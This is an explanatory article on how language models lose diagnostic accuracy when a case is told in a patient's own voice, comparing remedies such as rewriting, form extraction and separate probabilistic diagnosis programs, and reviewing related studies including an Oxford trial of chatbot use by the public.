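| Clinical | "denies" them by name | 8 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Socioeconomic | "I ain't seeing things" | 2 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Cultural | "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there" | 2 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

Most models therefore chose the dementia known for hallucinations when a patient denied having any in his own words. The references to phantoms and spirits can't fully explain this, because the plain denial in the socioeconomic voice had the same result. Unfamiliar vocabulary can't be the whole explanation either, because the socioeconomic account ends with the complete original question, which includes a statement in standard language that the man had no history of hallucinations.

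### A 9.6-point penalty

Singh and colleagues measured the effect across all 1,000 cases by comparing accuracy in the clinical voice with average accuracy in the two patient voices:

gap = clinical accuracy − (socioeconomic accuracy + cultural accuracy) / 2

The 12 models averaged 63.5% accuracy in the clinical voice and 53.9% in the patient voices, a gap of 9.6 percentage points. Every model did worse with the patient voices, by between 6.4 points (Mistral 7B) and 14.3 points (Llama 3.2 3B). Of the 24 comparisons between the clinical voice and a single patient voice, 23 remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

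Larger models were not clearly less affected. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, was the most accurate model in the clinical voice, at 75.2%, but it lost 11.7 points with the patient voices. This doesn't necessarily mean that it handled them worse than Mistral 7B did. Guessing would score 25% on these four-option questions, so Mistral 7B, at 53.0%, had less accuracy to lose. Measured as a share of accuracy above guessing, the two losses are the same:

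Mistral 7B: 6.4 / (53.0 − 25) = 23%

Mistral Small 24B: 11.7 / (75.2 − 25) = 23%

### Other explanations for the gap

The patient-voice accounts are longer than the clinical ones, averaging 261 words in the socioeconomic voice and 301 in the cultural voice. They also contain new material. In the socioeconomic voice, for instance, the shopkeeper says he put off seeing a doctor because of the cost. Singh and colleagues found that the gap persisted when they controlled for length, missing ages and added content.

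The control for added content relies on three other models, all Gemini models, to list the additions in each retelling and mark those that could change the diagnosis or treatment. Their counts of these additions differed, and the strictest model found only eight cases in which neither patient-voice account had any. But by all three counts, the gap was about the same regardless of how much the retelling added.

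A stronger test comes from 84 cases in which the patient's account also contained the full original question, as the shopkeeper's did. The models had every fact in clinical language but still scored 6.8 points lower than in the clinical voice. Neither missing facts nor a failure to translate lay wording can explain that loss, and the extra narrative seems to interfere with the answer. These cases are few and not a random sample, so the difference between 6.8 and 9.6 is a poor measure of how much the clinical wording helped.

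The controls do not rule out an effect of the generator's settings. Temperature controls how freely a model varies its choice of words. The team used 0.25 for the clinical voice, to keep it close to the original, and 0.90 for the patient voices, to make them distinctive. The clinical voice is also in the third person, while the patient voices are in the first. To separate these effects from voice, researchers would need a plain paraphrase of each case, written at a temperature of 0.90 and at the same length as the patient accounts. The 12-model analysis doesn't include one, so Singh and colleagues claim only that models are sensitive to these particular retellings.

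Real patients might also affect models differently. The clinical raters scored the realism of the clinical voice at 4.89 out of 5 on average, the socioeconomic voice at 4.64 and the cultural voice at 4.19, and they often disagreed about individual texts. In one text, a shopkeeper tells a doctor that the names of things "hide from my tongue like shy birds in a thicket", which few real shopkeepers would say. No sociolinguists or members of the communities concerned checked whether anyone talks like this. The socioeconomic voice is probably the better guide to real messages, and among the 11 models discussed below its penalty was nearly as large as the cultural voice's (9.2 points compared with 10.5).

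### Instructions, rewriting and fixed forms

The researchers compared several remedies. The simplest was an instruction to ignore how patients describe their symptoms and concentrate on the objective facts. They also tried asking the model to reason step by step, with and without this instruction.

Rewriting takes two calls to the same model. In the first, the model acts as a clinician and restates the account as a short case in standard medical terms. The prompt requires it to keep every reported or denied symptom, every number and all relevant history, to leave out emotions and money worries, and to add nothing. In the second call, the model receives only this rewrite, the question and the options, and answers with a single letter.

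Extraction also takes two calls, but in the first the model fills in a fixed form with fields such as age, symptoms, medicines and test results. More elaborate versions give the model the patient's account alongside the form, or add a reasoning step, reference ranges for lab results, risk calculators and a small drug database.

The table gives average results for 11 models. It leaves out Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B, a medically tuned model that could not carry out the rewriting task.

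| Method | Clinical voice | Patient voices | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Instruction to ignore the voice | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
| Instruction and reasoning | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Rewriting as a clinical case | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |
| Extraction into a form | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
| Patient's account plus the form | 62.6% | 56.1% | 6.5 |
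| Form, reasoning and medical tools | 53.5% | 49.5% | 4.0 |

The instruction narrowed the accuracy gap between the clinical voice and the patient voices by 14%, but only because accuracy in the clinical voice fell. Accuracy in the patient voices stayed at 54.7%. With step-by-step reasoning added, the instruction narrowed the gap by 22% and improved the answers to patients.

Rewriting roughly halved the accuracy gap between the clinical and patient voices, from 9.8 points to 4.7. About three-quarters of this change came from a 3.9-point gain in the patient voices, and the rest from a 1.2-point loss in the clinical voice. Ten of the 11 models answered the patient voices more accurately after rewriting. In the shopkeeper's case, the number of models choosing Pick's disease rose from two to eight in the cultural voice and from two to five in the socioeconomic voice.

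Extraction closed almost as much of the gap, but by levelling down, that is, by making results worse for the better-served group. Accuracy fell by 8.1 points in the clinical voice and 3.2 points in the patient voices. Extraction was 7.1 points less accurate than rewriting on the patient voices, and less accurate for all 11 models.

The version with medical tools has the smallest gap in the table and the lowest accuracy. It got wrong 34.2% of the patient-voice questions that the models had answered correctly without help. In the seven-model version of the paper, Singh and colleagues proposed this kind of pipeline as their main remedy because it brought the gap close to zero with what they considered a modest loss of accuracy. In the larger study, they found that a simple rewrite was much more accurate and had a similar gap, so a developer who compared only the gaps would choose the least accurate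 system.

Judged only on accuracy, rewriting did no better for the patient voices than step-by-step reasoning without rewriting. Both reached 58.6%, and reasoning also raised accuracy in the clinical voice. Results were more equal across voices with rewriting, however. The two methods might work better together, and the researchers suggest combining them as a next step, since the model in their rewriting test had to answer without any reasoning.

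### Why the fixed form did worse

The form loses more of the patient's information than the rewrite does. A model estimated how many facts each one kept by comparing it with the original account.

| Voice | Facts kept by the rewrite | Facts kept by the form |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 96% | 80% |
| Socioeconomic | 84% | 73% |
| Cultural | 81% | 72% |

The forms often left out what the patient had been exposed to, which symptoms they had denied, and the type of scan. Coded vocabularies similarly lose details. Badly formatted output was not the main problem. Software could read about 96% of the forms, and on questions where it could read all three, rewriting was still 6.8 points more accurate.

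This comparison between prose and forms is confounded because the two prompts gave different instructions about remedies. The extraction prompt required the model to remove home remedies and traditional medicine, while the rewriting prompt required it to keep any remedy the patient had taken. A herbal remedy can cause side effects or interact with a drug, so a form with a field for remedies might have performed better.

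Rewriting also outperforms direct prompting partly because it changes the wording of the question. With direct prompting, the model reads the patient's version, such as "What's going on with me?" In the second call of the rewriting method, it receives the exam's own question. Only 30% of the socioeconomic accounts and 58% of the cultural ones include the exam's wording. In the 207 cases where both accounts include it, rewriting still narrowed the gap, by 3.3 points compared with 5.6 in the other cases.

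Some of the improvement could also come from models having seen MedQA questions in training, if a rewrite helps them recognise a familiar case. Rewriting narrowed the gap by 5.4 points on questions from MedQA's training set and by 3.4 points on those from the test set. Memorisation of the training-set questions might explain the difference, but the test set is public too, and only 139 of the 1,000 questions came from it.

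### Invented details and lost facts

Although the prompt told the models to add nothing, they often added details that a clinical case would normally contain. In 34% of rewrites of the patient voices, they added a numeric age that the patient had not given, with a median error of eight years. An error of that size can matter because the likely causes of chest pain or memory loss change with age.

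The models also invented vital signs, lab values or doses that had no basis in the account. This happened in 29% of rewrites in the socioeconomic voice, 19% in the cultural voice and 8% in the clinical voice. About 12% of the invented values matched the original exam question, which suggests that models sometimes recalled the case from training, as they could not do for a real patient.

Invented content appeared in 5% of patient-voice rewrites by Google's Gemma 3 12B and 39% of those by Ministral 8B. Ministral was also the only one of the 11 models whose accuracy on the patient voices fell after rewriting, by 2.6 points.

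Singh and colleagues estimate that each clinically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by 1.0 point. Rewrites in the patient voices averaged about 2.8 such additions. If the additions caused the errors and their effects add up, they lowered accuracy by nearly three points. A rewriter that invented nothing might then raise accuracy by much more than the present 3.9 points. The estimate is rough, because models may invent more when a case is hard to understand.

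A program can catch many of these inventions by checking whether each number in the rewrite also appears in the patient's account. Singh and colleagues counted them with automatic checks of this kind. But such a check would miss stock phrases like "no known drug allergies", which the models often added for patients who had said nothing about allergies. A doctor who relied on that phrase could prescribe a drug the patient is allergic to.

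Rewrites also omit facts, and this may account for most of the remaining gap. In a sample of 100 cases, the patient voices were no longer at a disadvantage after the researchers adjusted for how many facts each rewrite had kept. However, the disadvantage in that sample was only 2.0 points before this adjustment, compared with 4.7 in the full set. A single model was used to identify the missing facts, and no clinician checked its output.

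Some losses may be hard to prevent with a better prompt. The models had to remove money worries and keep symptoms, but the shopkeeper's trouble with his accounts is both a money worry and evidence that he can no longer plan and organise. Deciding what to remove requires judging which details are medically relevant, which is already part of diagnosis.

Some models can't reliably do the rewriting task. OpenBioLLM had a gap of 7.2 points when it answered directly, similar to that of several other models. With rewriting, only 23% of its responses contained a usable answer, and its overall accuracy fell by 37.9 points. Including it in the average turns a gain of 2.2 points from rewriting into a loss of about 1.2. OpenBioLLM's medical tuning may have weakened its ability to follow instructions, but such tuning does not always have this effect. MedGemma 4B, Google's medical model, gained 3.1 points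 on the patient voices with rewriting.

### System 2 Attention

The two-call method resembles one that Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) proposed in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*. They argued that a model's attention mechanism gives weight to irrelevant words simply because they are in the prompt. If a prompt repeatedly mentions a city, for example, the model becomes more likely to name it as someone's birthplace, even when those mentions have nothing to do with that person. In their method, the model first rewrites the prompt without the irrelevant or opinionated parts, then answers using only the new version. "System 2" is a term from psychology for slow, deliberate thinking, as opposed to fast, automatic thinking (System 1).

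They tested the method with Llama 2 70B on 200 general knowledge questions. Each prompt contained a comment from the user that suggested the right answer, suggested a wrong one or cast doubt on the right one.

| Prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Question with the user's comment | 62.8% |
| The same, with an instruction to answer without bias | 71.7% |
| Rewritten question together with the original | 74.5% |
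| Rewritten question only | 80.3% |
| Question that never contained a comment | 82.0% |

Rewriting recovered most of the loss, and the instruction recovered less than half. Step-by-step reasoning helped in Singh and colleagues' study but not here, possibly because the types of question differ. Reasoning through a clinical case can bring its findings together, but a question about which actor plays in a band needs little reasoning.

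System 2 Attention mainly removes text. A medical rewriter also has to translate what it keeps, so it has more chances to introduce errors. Weston and Sukhbaatar noticed that weaker models sometimes cut a long passage short even when only copying it.

Their result for the rewritten question together with the original creates a dilemma for medicine. Keeping the patient's words guards against lost facts but also keeps the text that misled the model. Consistent with this, Singh and colleagues found that models still did worse when the patient's story accompanied the full exam question, and that adding the story to the extracted form raised accuracy but widened the gap. They did not test the story alongside a prose rewrite. They recommend that the clinician always sees the original account, which avoids the problem because the clinician, not the model, would check for missing facts.

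### Tests by other researchers

Independent studies have tested parts of this approach, though not the three voices. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025) describes exam questions with an added distraction, such as a medical word used in a non-medical sense or a mention of an unrelated health condition. These distractions reduced accuracy by up to 17.9%, and neither medical fine-tuning nor giving the model reference text solved the problem. The cultural voice contains many similar phrases, such as the shopkeeper's "no fever to burn away this cloud".

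The closest test of rewriting is *EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026). The researchers added one irrelevant sentence to each MedQA question, chosen to pull a model towards a wrong answer. In one case, the patient's aunt remarks that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers, and the model changes its answer from smudge cells to teardrop cells. The researchers then tried System 2 Attention on three models with about 8 billion parameters.

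| Model | With the distracting sentence | With an instruction to ignore it | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.7% | 40.5% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3 Meerkat 8B (medical) | 37.7% | 37.6% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.7% | 33.2% | 36.5% |

Rewriting helped all three models, by between 2.8 and 15.0 points, and the instruction helped none of them. Singh and colleagues found broadly the same. The size of the benefit is less consistent. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B were in both studies. Rewriting improved their answers to the patient voices by similar amounts, 7.0 and 7.4 points, but with distracting sentences, Llama gained five times as much as Qwen. A developer therefore can't assume that a gain on one kind of text will carry over to another.

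The benefit depended on whether the rewrite left out the distracting sentence. When it kept the sentence, accuracy rose by at most 0.9 points. Instructions may do so little because a model can identify a detail as irrelevant and still use it. In an example from Hong and colleagues, Llama labelled the parrot a red herring while reasoning step by step, then used it as a clue anyway.

Hong and colleagues' own method works inside the model. It finds the sentence that most influences the answer and, if that sentence does not fit the rest of the case, stops the model from attending to it. Accuracy rose by 16.7 to 22.8 points on the distracting questions but fell by 1.5 to 2.1 points on ordinary ones. The method took less than a second per question, compared with three to four seconds for rewriting and about 0.04 seconds for a direct answer. However, it needs access to the model's internals and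 a list of possible answers. It is also unlikely to help with the shopkeeper, because his whole account is in his own voice and no single sentence stands out.

Some evidence on dialect comes from search. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) reports a test of 647 queries in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. GPT-5-mini rewrote the queries in mainstream English, and the researchers checked whether six search systems then ranked the correct document higher. Three systems improved and the other three did not change. The systems that already handled the dialect well gained least, and rewriting did not eliminate the gap with mainstream English in any system that had a significant one. Rewriting has also had partial success in diagnosis, but finding a document is a much simpler task. The researchers also warn that the rewriter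 may add or drop medical content.

None of these tests used a leading model to make the diagnosis. Singh and colleagues chose open models of up to 24 billion parameters because hospitals can run them on their own computers. Leading models are much better at diagnosis in general. On *KlinikeBench* (2026), a test in which models gather information before they diagnose, Claude Opus 5 was right in 90.7% of cases and the older GPT-4o in 66.4%. That benchmark did not compare different ways of describing the same case, so it does not show how much accuracy Claude Opus 5 would lose with the shopkeeper's own account, or whether a rewrite would help.

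## Separating the reading of symptoms from the diagnosis

Even after a patient's account is rewritten, a language model still makes the diagnosis and may over-focus on particular diseases. In another design, the language model only turns the patient's words into standard findings. A separate program then ranks the diseases, using tables that anyone can inspect and edit. Designers can correct misread wording in the language model separately from wrong base rates in the tables.

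Programs that diagnose from structured signs and symptoms are much older than language models. *MoBayes*, an April 2026 paper on a system that separates reading symptoms from diagnosis, cites a 1972 program that diagnosed acute abdominal pain and outperformed senior surgeons. Such programs never came into routine use, partly because doctors had to enter each case in the program's own vocabulary. A language model can now put the case into that vocabulary during an ordinary conversation.

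### How MoBayes reaches a diagnosis

The language model in MoBayes, which is never given the disease probabilities, puts the program's questions into plain English and records each answer as a finding, a value and a level of confidence. For example, it records "I think I had a fever" as "fever, yes, uncertain".

The program uses two sets of figures: the base rate of each of 49 diseases, and how often each of 314 findings occurs in each disease. The researchers calculated both from about 1.03 million artificial patient records in the *DDXPlus* dataset (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022). They scaled the counts for each disease and finding to a total of 100, then added one to the count for every possible value. A yes-or-no finding that never occurred with a disease therefore gets a probability of 1/102, about 1%, rather than zero, which would let a single unexpected answer permanently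 rule out the disease.

The program starts from the base rates. After each answer, it multiplies every disease's probability by a weight and rescales the results to add up to 1:

weight = c × P(answer | disease) + (1 − c)

Here c is the confidence, which is 1 for a plain yes or no, 0.5 for "I think so" and as low as 0.05 for a contradictory reply. Suppose a finding occurs in 80% of patients with one disease and 20% of patients with another. A plain yes favours the first disease by four to one (0.8 / 0.2), while "I think so" favours it by only 1.5 to one (0.9 / 0.6). The ranking therefore reflects the patient's doubt, which a concept code alone would not record.

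To choose the next question, the program calculates how much each possible question would reduce its uncertainty on average:

gain = H(now) − sum over answers of P(answer) × H(after that answer)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely diseases have an entropy of 1 bit. Asking about a finding that occurs in 90% of patients with one disease and 10% of patients with the other would gain 0.53 bits. Asking about a finding that occurs in 60% and 50% would gain less than 0.01 bits, so the program would ask about the first finding.

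After at least 12 questions, the program gives a diagnosis as soon as the probability of the leading disease reaches a chosen threshold. If it runs out of questions first, it gives no diagnosis. With OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-nano as the language model, a threshold of 0.2 produced a diagnosis for 96% of patients, and 81% of those diagnoses were right. A threshold of 0.95 produced a diagnosis for 64% of patients, and 88% of those were right. If the probabilities were accurate, at least 95% should have been right, so the program's probabilities may be too high, though only 32 patients received a diagnosis at this threshold.

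### Accuracy on common, medium and rare diseases

The researchers divided the 49 diseases into three groups by frequency. They compared MoBayes with the larger GPT-5.4, which conducted the whole interview and made the diagnosis alone.

| Disease group | Patients | MoBayes with GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 20 | 90% | 55% |
| Medium | 17 | 71% | 71% |
| Rare | 13 | 69% | 54% |
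| All | 50 | 78% | 60% |

The model alone put the right disease first about as often for rare diseases as for common ones, although *MoBayes* describes it as degrading sharply on rare diseases. MoBayes put the right disease first for seven more patients in the common group and only two more in the rare group. This is evidence of better diagnosis on these cases, but little evidence that MoBayes corrects over-focus on common diseases. The scores also vary between runs. Elsewhere in the paper, what appears to be the same set-up scored 70% and 76%.

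GPT-5.4 had to name diseases from memory, whereas MoBayes could choose only from the list of 49. This probably doesn't explain the gap, because on a larger set of 100 patients, GPT-5.4-nano scored only 40% when the researchers gave it the list, and MoBayes scored 82% with the same small model.

### Test patients made from similar tables

The test favours MoBayes in a more important way. To create each DDXPlus patient, Fansi Tchango and colleagues drew a disease, then drew each finding from a table for that disease, age and sex. They mostly treated the findings as independent once the disease was known. MoBayes makes the same assumption, and its tables come from a million patients created this way, so it has nearly reconstructed the process that generated its test cases. In real patients, findings such as fever and chills tend to occur together.

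DDXPlus also leaves out some difficult patients. Fansi Tchango and colleagues ran every case through a commercial diagnosis program and discarded those where the program did not list the true disease.

The MoBayes researchers tried to remove this advantage by having a language model supply the tables. In one experiment, GPT-5.4 estimated how often each finding occurs in 18 diseases and, in a separate step, supplied the figures for generating the patients. MoBayes no longer led the larger model: it scored 70% with GPT-5.4-nano, against 72% for GPT-5.4 alone. With Google's Gemini models, it scored 64%, against 70% for the larger model alone. MoBayes still improved on GPT-5.4-nano alone, which scored 52%, and cost about a tenth as much per token as the larger models.

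Accuracy fell further when the tables and patients came from different models, to 52% with GPT-5.4's tables and Gemini's patients and 42% the other way round. Only about half of the patients' findings had an entry in the other model's tables, and the program ignored the rest. On 100 cases derived from exam questions, MoBayes scored 70%, while GPT-5.4-nano alone scored 71% with step-by-step reasoning.

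*ProbMedTOD* (Saley, Gurnani and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar design on real hospital notes, although a language model still played the patients. Its program estimates disease probabilities from a network of risk factors, diseases and symptoms. Another language model built this network from a small set of notes and medical web pages. The separation is looser than in MoBayes, because the interviewing model sees the probabilities and makes the final diagnosis. The table shows how often the system put the right disease first.

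| Model | DDXPlus, alone | DDXPlus, with network | Hospital lung cases, alone | Hospital lung cases, with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 37% | 48% | 38% | 49% |
| Qwen3 32B | 52% | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 67% | 63% | 64% |

The network helped the small model as much on real notes as on artificial patients, so the benefit does not depend entirely on synthetic data. The network did little or nothing for the stronger models. When Saley and colleagues replaced it with one built from a million DDXPlus cases, Qwen3 8B rose from 48% to 63% on DDXPlus, so 15 points of its total 26-point gain came from tables that matched the test patients unusually well.

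### Changing the base rates

When the base rates are stored in explicit tables, a hospital can replace them with its own figures without changing the language model. *MoBayes* compared three sets of base rates on the same 50 patients. Accuracy was 70% both with rates counted from the training records and with equal rates for every disease, and 74% with separate rates for each age group and sex.

Giving every disease the same base rate raised accuracy on rare diseases from 62% to 77% and lowered it on those of medium frequency from 76% to 65%. Each change amounts to two patients. Base rates had little effect overall, probably because at least 12 answers followed them. They would matter more for a chatbot that answers after one message containing two symptoms. Equal rates also build base-rate neglect into the program, which may help in a test with many rare cases but do harm in an ordinary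 clinic.

The DDXPlus rates would be wrong for a clinic too. To include enough patients with every disease, Fansi Tchango and colleagues raised all rates below 10% to 10%. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 a year would therefore be counted as 10,000 times as common as it is. A clinic that used these tables unchanged would over-focus on rare diseases, but its staff could find and correct the error in one column, which is easier than finding and correcting a language model's implicit base rates.

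The same applies to stereotypes about who gets a disease. The program can use race only if the tables include it. A language model that fills in the tables might still add its own bias, but the bias would be in a number that a doctor can check against published rates.

### Coded findings and scores in NSIDDx

*NSIDDx* (Aarav Singh, 2026, not the Singh who led the rewriting study) describes a system for clinics that lack specialists and reliable internet access. A language model with 9 billion parameters, running on an ordinary computer, summarises the case and lists the symptoms the patient has and those they deny. Software then matches each symptom to a Human Phenotype Ontology term, either by exact wording or by the similarity of embeddings. Each term is scored +1 if present, −1 if denied and 0 if not mentioned in the record.

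The system compares these terms with disease profiles from two sources. One combines the ontology with MONDO, a catalogue of diseases, and covers about 10,800 diseases. The other is PrimeKG, a medical knowledge graph. Two formulas score each disease:

matrix score = (matching findings − contradictions) / findings in the disease's profile

hybrid score = 0.5 × (shared / patient's findings) + 0.5 × (shared / all findings in either list)

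NSIDDx makes the evidence visible, but its hybrid score ignores denied symptoms. Neither formula includes a base rate, so two diseases with the same profile get the same score even if one is a thousand times as common.

The matrix score favours diseases with short profiles, which is another kind of over-focus. In one case with 14 findings, an intellectual disability disorder that explained only one of them scored a perfect 1.000, while a chromosome disorder that explained 12 scored 0.625. The hybrid score reversed the order, giving them 0.071 and 0.762, so Singh uses it when searching the whole catalogue.

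The language model also proposes five diagnoses of its own, and the scores are used to check them. Singh tested the system on published reports of unusual cases, 500 chosen at random and 250 chosen because the diagnosis had an exact entry in the catalogues. One case can fall into several categories.

| Failure | 500 random cases | 250 cases with a catalogue entry |
|---|---|---|
| No finding coded | 2.4% | 2.0% |
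| Right disease missing from the model's five | 24.4% | 25.6% |
| Right disease matched only by similar meaning, not shared words | 41.6% | 28.0% |
| No support from either knowledge source | 70.0% | 62.8% |
| At least one of these | 96.8% | 93.2% |

The language model's five diagnoses included the right disease in about three-quarters of cases in both groups, counting names with a similar meaning as matches. They included its exact name in 6.6% of cases in the random group and 14.0% in the second group. The symbolic scores put the right disease in their top five in at most 5% and 8% of cases respectively, even when similar meanings counted. Singh attributes this poor result to sparse disease profiles. Missing profiles cannot explain it in the second group, because every correct diagnosis there had a profile, though many profiles may have been incomplete.

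Twelve of the random cases had no coded findings. The language model still included the right disease in ten of them because it could read the summary. A system that relied only on codes would have had no input for these cases. This is a more extreme version of the accuracy loss seen when models reduced the patient's account to a fixed form.

### Denied symptoms recorded as present

Singh found 26 cases in which the software turned a denied symptom into a positive finding. A patient who denied haemoptysis (coughing up blood) received the code for haemoptysis. A denial of pain became "pain insensitivity", and an unremarkable family history became "hereditary fructose intolerance". Singh does not report how many denials the software handled, so the error rate is unknown.

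Embeddings make it easy to mistake a denied symptom for a reported one. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) explains that common measures of text similarity mainly reflect whether two texts share a topic, and a symptom and its denial share one. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), the similarity between "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" was 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96 in three embedding models. NSIDDx uses a different embedding model, but it accepts any match above 0.7.

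An invented case shows how such an error affects the scores. A patient has a cough, fever and weight loss, and denies coughing up blood (haemoptysis). The profiles of diseases X and Y each list ten findings, including the patient's three symptoms, but only X's includes haemoptysis.

| Score | Disease | Denial coded correctly | Denial coded as present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix | X | (3 − 1) / 10 = 0.20 | 4 / 10 = 0.40 |
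| Matrix | Y | 3 / 10 = 0.30 | 3 / 10 = 0.30 |
| Hybrid | X | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Hybrid | Y | 0.65 | 0.51 |

The error moves X from second place to first on the matrix score and breaks a tie in X's favour on the hybrid score. Every step after the mapping works correctly, so the scores don't reveal the error.

A program that uses Bayes' rule could do worse if it records a denial as a yes. Suppose 40% of patients with disease X cough up blood and 2% of patients with disease Y do. A denial multiplies the odds of X against Y by 0.6 / 0.98 = 0.61, while a positive answer multiplies them by 20, so the mistake inflates the odds about 33-fold. Reversing a finding causes the largest errors when that finding is one of those that best distinguish the two diseases.

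False findings were also common in MoBayes's errors. In 41 of the 83 wrong diagnoses examined, which were made with six different language models, the system had recorded more than two findings that the patient did not have. The model playing the patient occasionally invented symptoms, so some of these findings probably did not come from misread answers.

Singh also traces the opposite error, in a 64-year-old woman with sarcoidosis. The language model listed seven denied symptoms, including cough, fever and weight loss, but the case report did not explicitly deny six of them. Sarcoidosis got a matrix score of −0.024, which put it last, although the language model had named it first. The score equals −1/41, which would fit a profile of 41 findings with one more contradiction than matches. After a researcher removed the six false denials, the score rose to 0.073 (3/41), and adding an enlarged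 spleen raised it to 0.098 (4/41), with sarcoidosis then ranked first.

The comparison is imperfect because the corrected list also contains skin nodules that the original list lacked. Still, a system that relied only on the scores would have rejected a correct diagnosis because of symptoms nobody had denied. NSIDDx displayed the conflict, which someone with the original report could resolve.

A safer method is to identify the symptom first and decide separately whether the patient has it. Saley and colleagues retrieve up to ten candidate symptoms for each answer, and a language model then marks each one as confirmed, denied or not mentioned. Matching "no blood when I cough" to haemoptysis then does no harm, provided the model marks haemoptysis as denied.

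### Findings and diseases outside the tables

MoBayes can diagnose only the diseases in its tables. It can abstain if none of them fits, but it may give a confident wrong answer if one of them fits fairly well. Saley and colleagues measured the effect of leaving out the right disease, using a score of 1 when the right disease comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, a strong model, the network's final list left out the right disease in 22% of DDXPlus cases, and the model scored 0.23 lower on those cases with the network than without it. When the list included the right disease, the network raised the score by only 0.05.

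The system can also miss findings that patients describe in unexpected ways. *An artificial intelligence framework for end-to-end rare disease phenotyping from clinical notes* (2026) reports a clinician-reviewed analysis of the ontology terms that its software missed. Most were expressed indirectly in the notes, through unusual wording or context, and only 3% were clearly documented. Patients probably describe symptoms indirectly even more often than the professionals who wrote those notes.

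MoBayes extracts several findings from the patient's opening message, but after that it uses only the answer to the question it has just asked. If a patient replies to a question about fever with "No, but my left leg has swollen up", the program records the absence of fever and ignores the leg. A language model working alone could use both findings.

The language model can also misinterpret table entries when it turns them into questions. The MoBayes tables list "heartbreaking" as a type of pain, along with others such as "tugging". In a published session, the language model asked a simulated patient with a collapsed lung whether the pain was "heartbreaking or emotionally overwhelming", and the patient said yes. The diagnosis was still correct, but the program had recorded an answer about feelings as a description of chest pain.

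The ranking program cannot detect such mistakes because it receives only the recorded findings, not the patient's words. NSIDDx lets a clinician add or remove findings and run the scores again, but this helps only if the clinician compares the recorded findings with the patient's original account. A system for patients could read its record back in everyday language, for example "You are coughing up blood", and have the patient check it before ranking any diseases.

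## Missing symptoms and patients' own diagnoses

A patient who checks the recorded findings can correct a wrong one but may not notice that an important symptom is missing. Input normalisation can't detect the omission either, because it works only on what the patient has written. The best evidence on this problem comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial that Bean, Payne and colleagues, mostly at the University of Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

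### The Oxford trial

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to play the patient in one or two of ten written scenarios. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right action for each. Four other doctors listed the plausible conditions, and a participant's conditions counted as correct if they included at least one from that list.

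The trial randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine or the National Health Service website. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition from the full scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Participant named one in the final answer |
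|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants using chatbots, which implies that the control group succeeded up to about 48% of the time. On their own, the models chose the right action 56.3% of the time. Participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

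On average, the models named a relevant condition about 26 percentage points less often when talking to a participant than when given the full scenario. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. Fuller accounts of symptoms would mainly reduce the first drop, because the larger second drop occurred after the model had already mentioned a relevant condition. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and 38.7% of the conditions that participants then listed were correct. Participants were therefore only slightly better at picking out the right suggestions than if they had chosen at random.

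Medical vocabulary probably contributed little to either loss, because the researchers deliberately chose common conditions whose symptoms people can describe without specialist terms.

### What participants left out

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. One person with the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones.

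Two participants described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one wrote that the headache had come on suddenly. The model told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The researchers present this as an example of inconsistent answers to similar messages. The missing detail could also help explain the difference, since a sudden onset is one of the main warning signs of this kind of haemorrhage, although a severe headache with a stiff neck needs urgent attention however it began.

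Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to discuss. In two cases, the model itself narrowed the conversation by writing at length about a single term in the message that was not central to the scenario ("pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other). In a kidney stone case, Llama 3 misread the symptoms at first, but the participant steered it back to the right conclusion.

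The participants were not ill, and they could reread their symptoms in the scenario. Real patients have to notice their symptoms first, so they might leave out more, although they also have a stronger reason to answer carefully. The models date from 2024, and one of the researchers acknowledges in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that people often object to such studies because AI moves faster than academic publishing. That objection is fair for the models' medical knowledge, but these models already named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario, so a more knowledgeable model could improve that figure by only about five percentage points.

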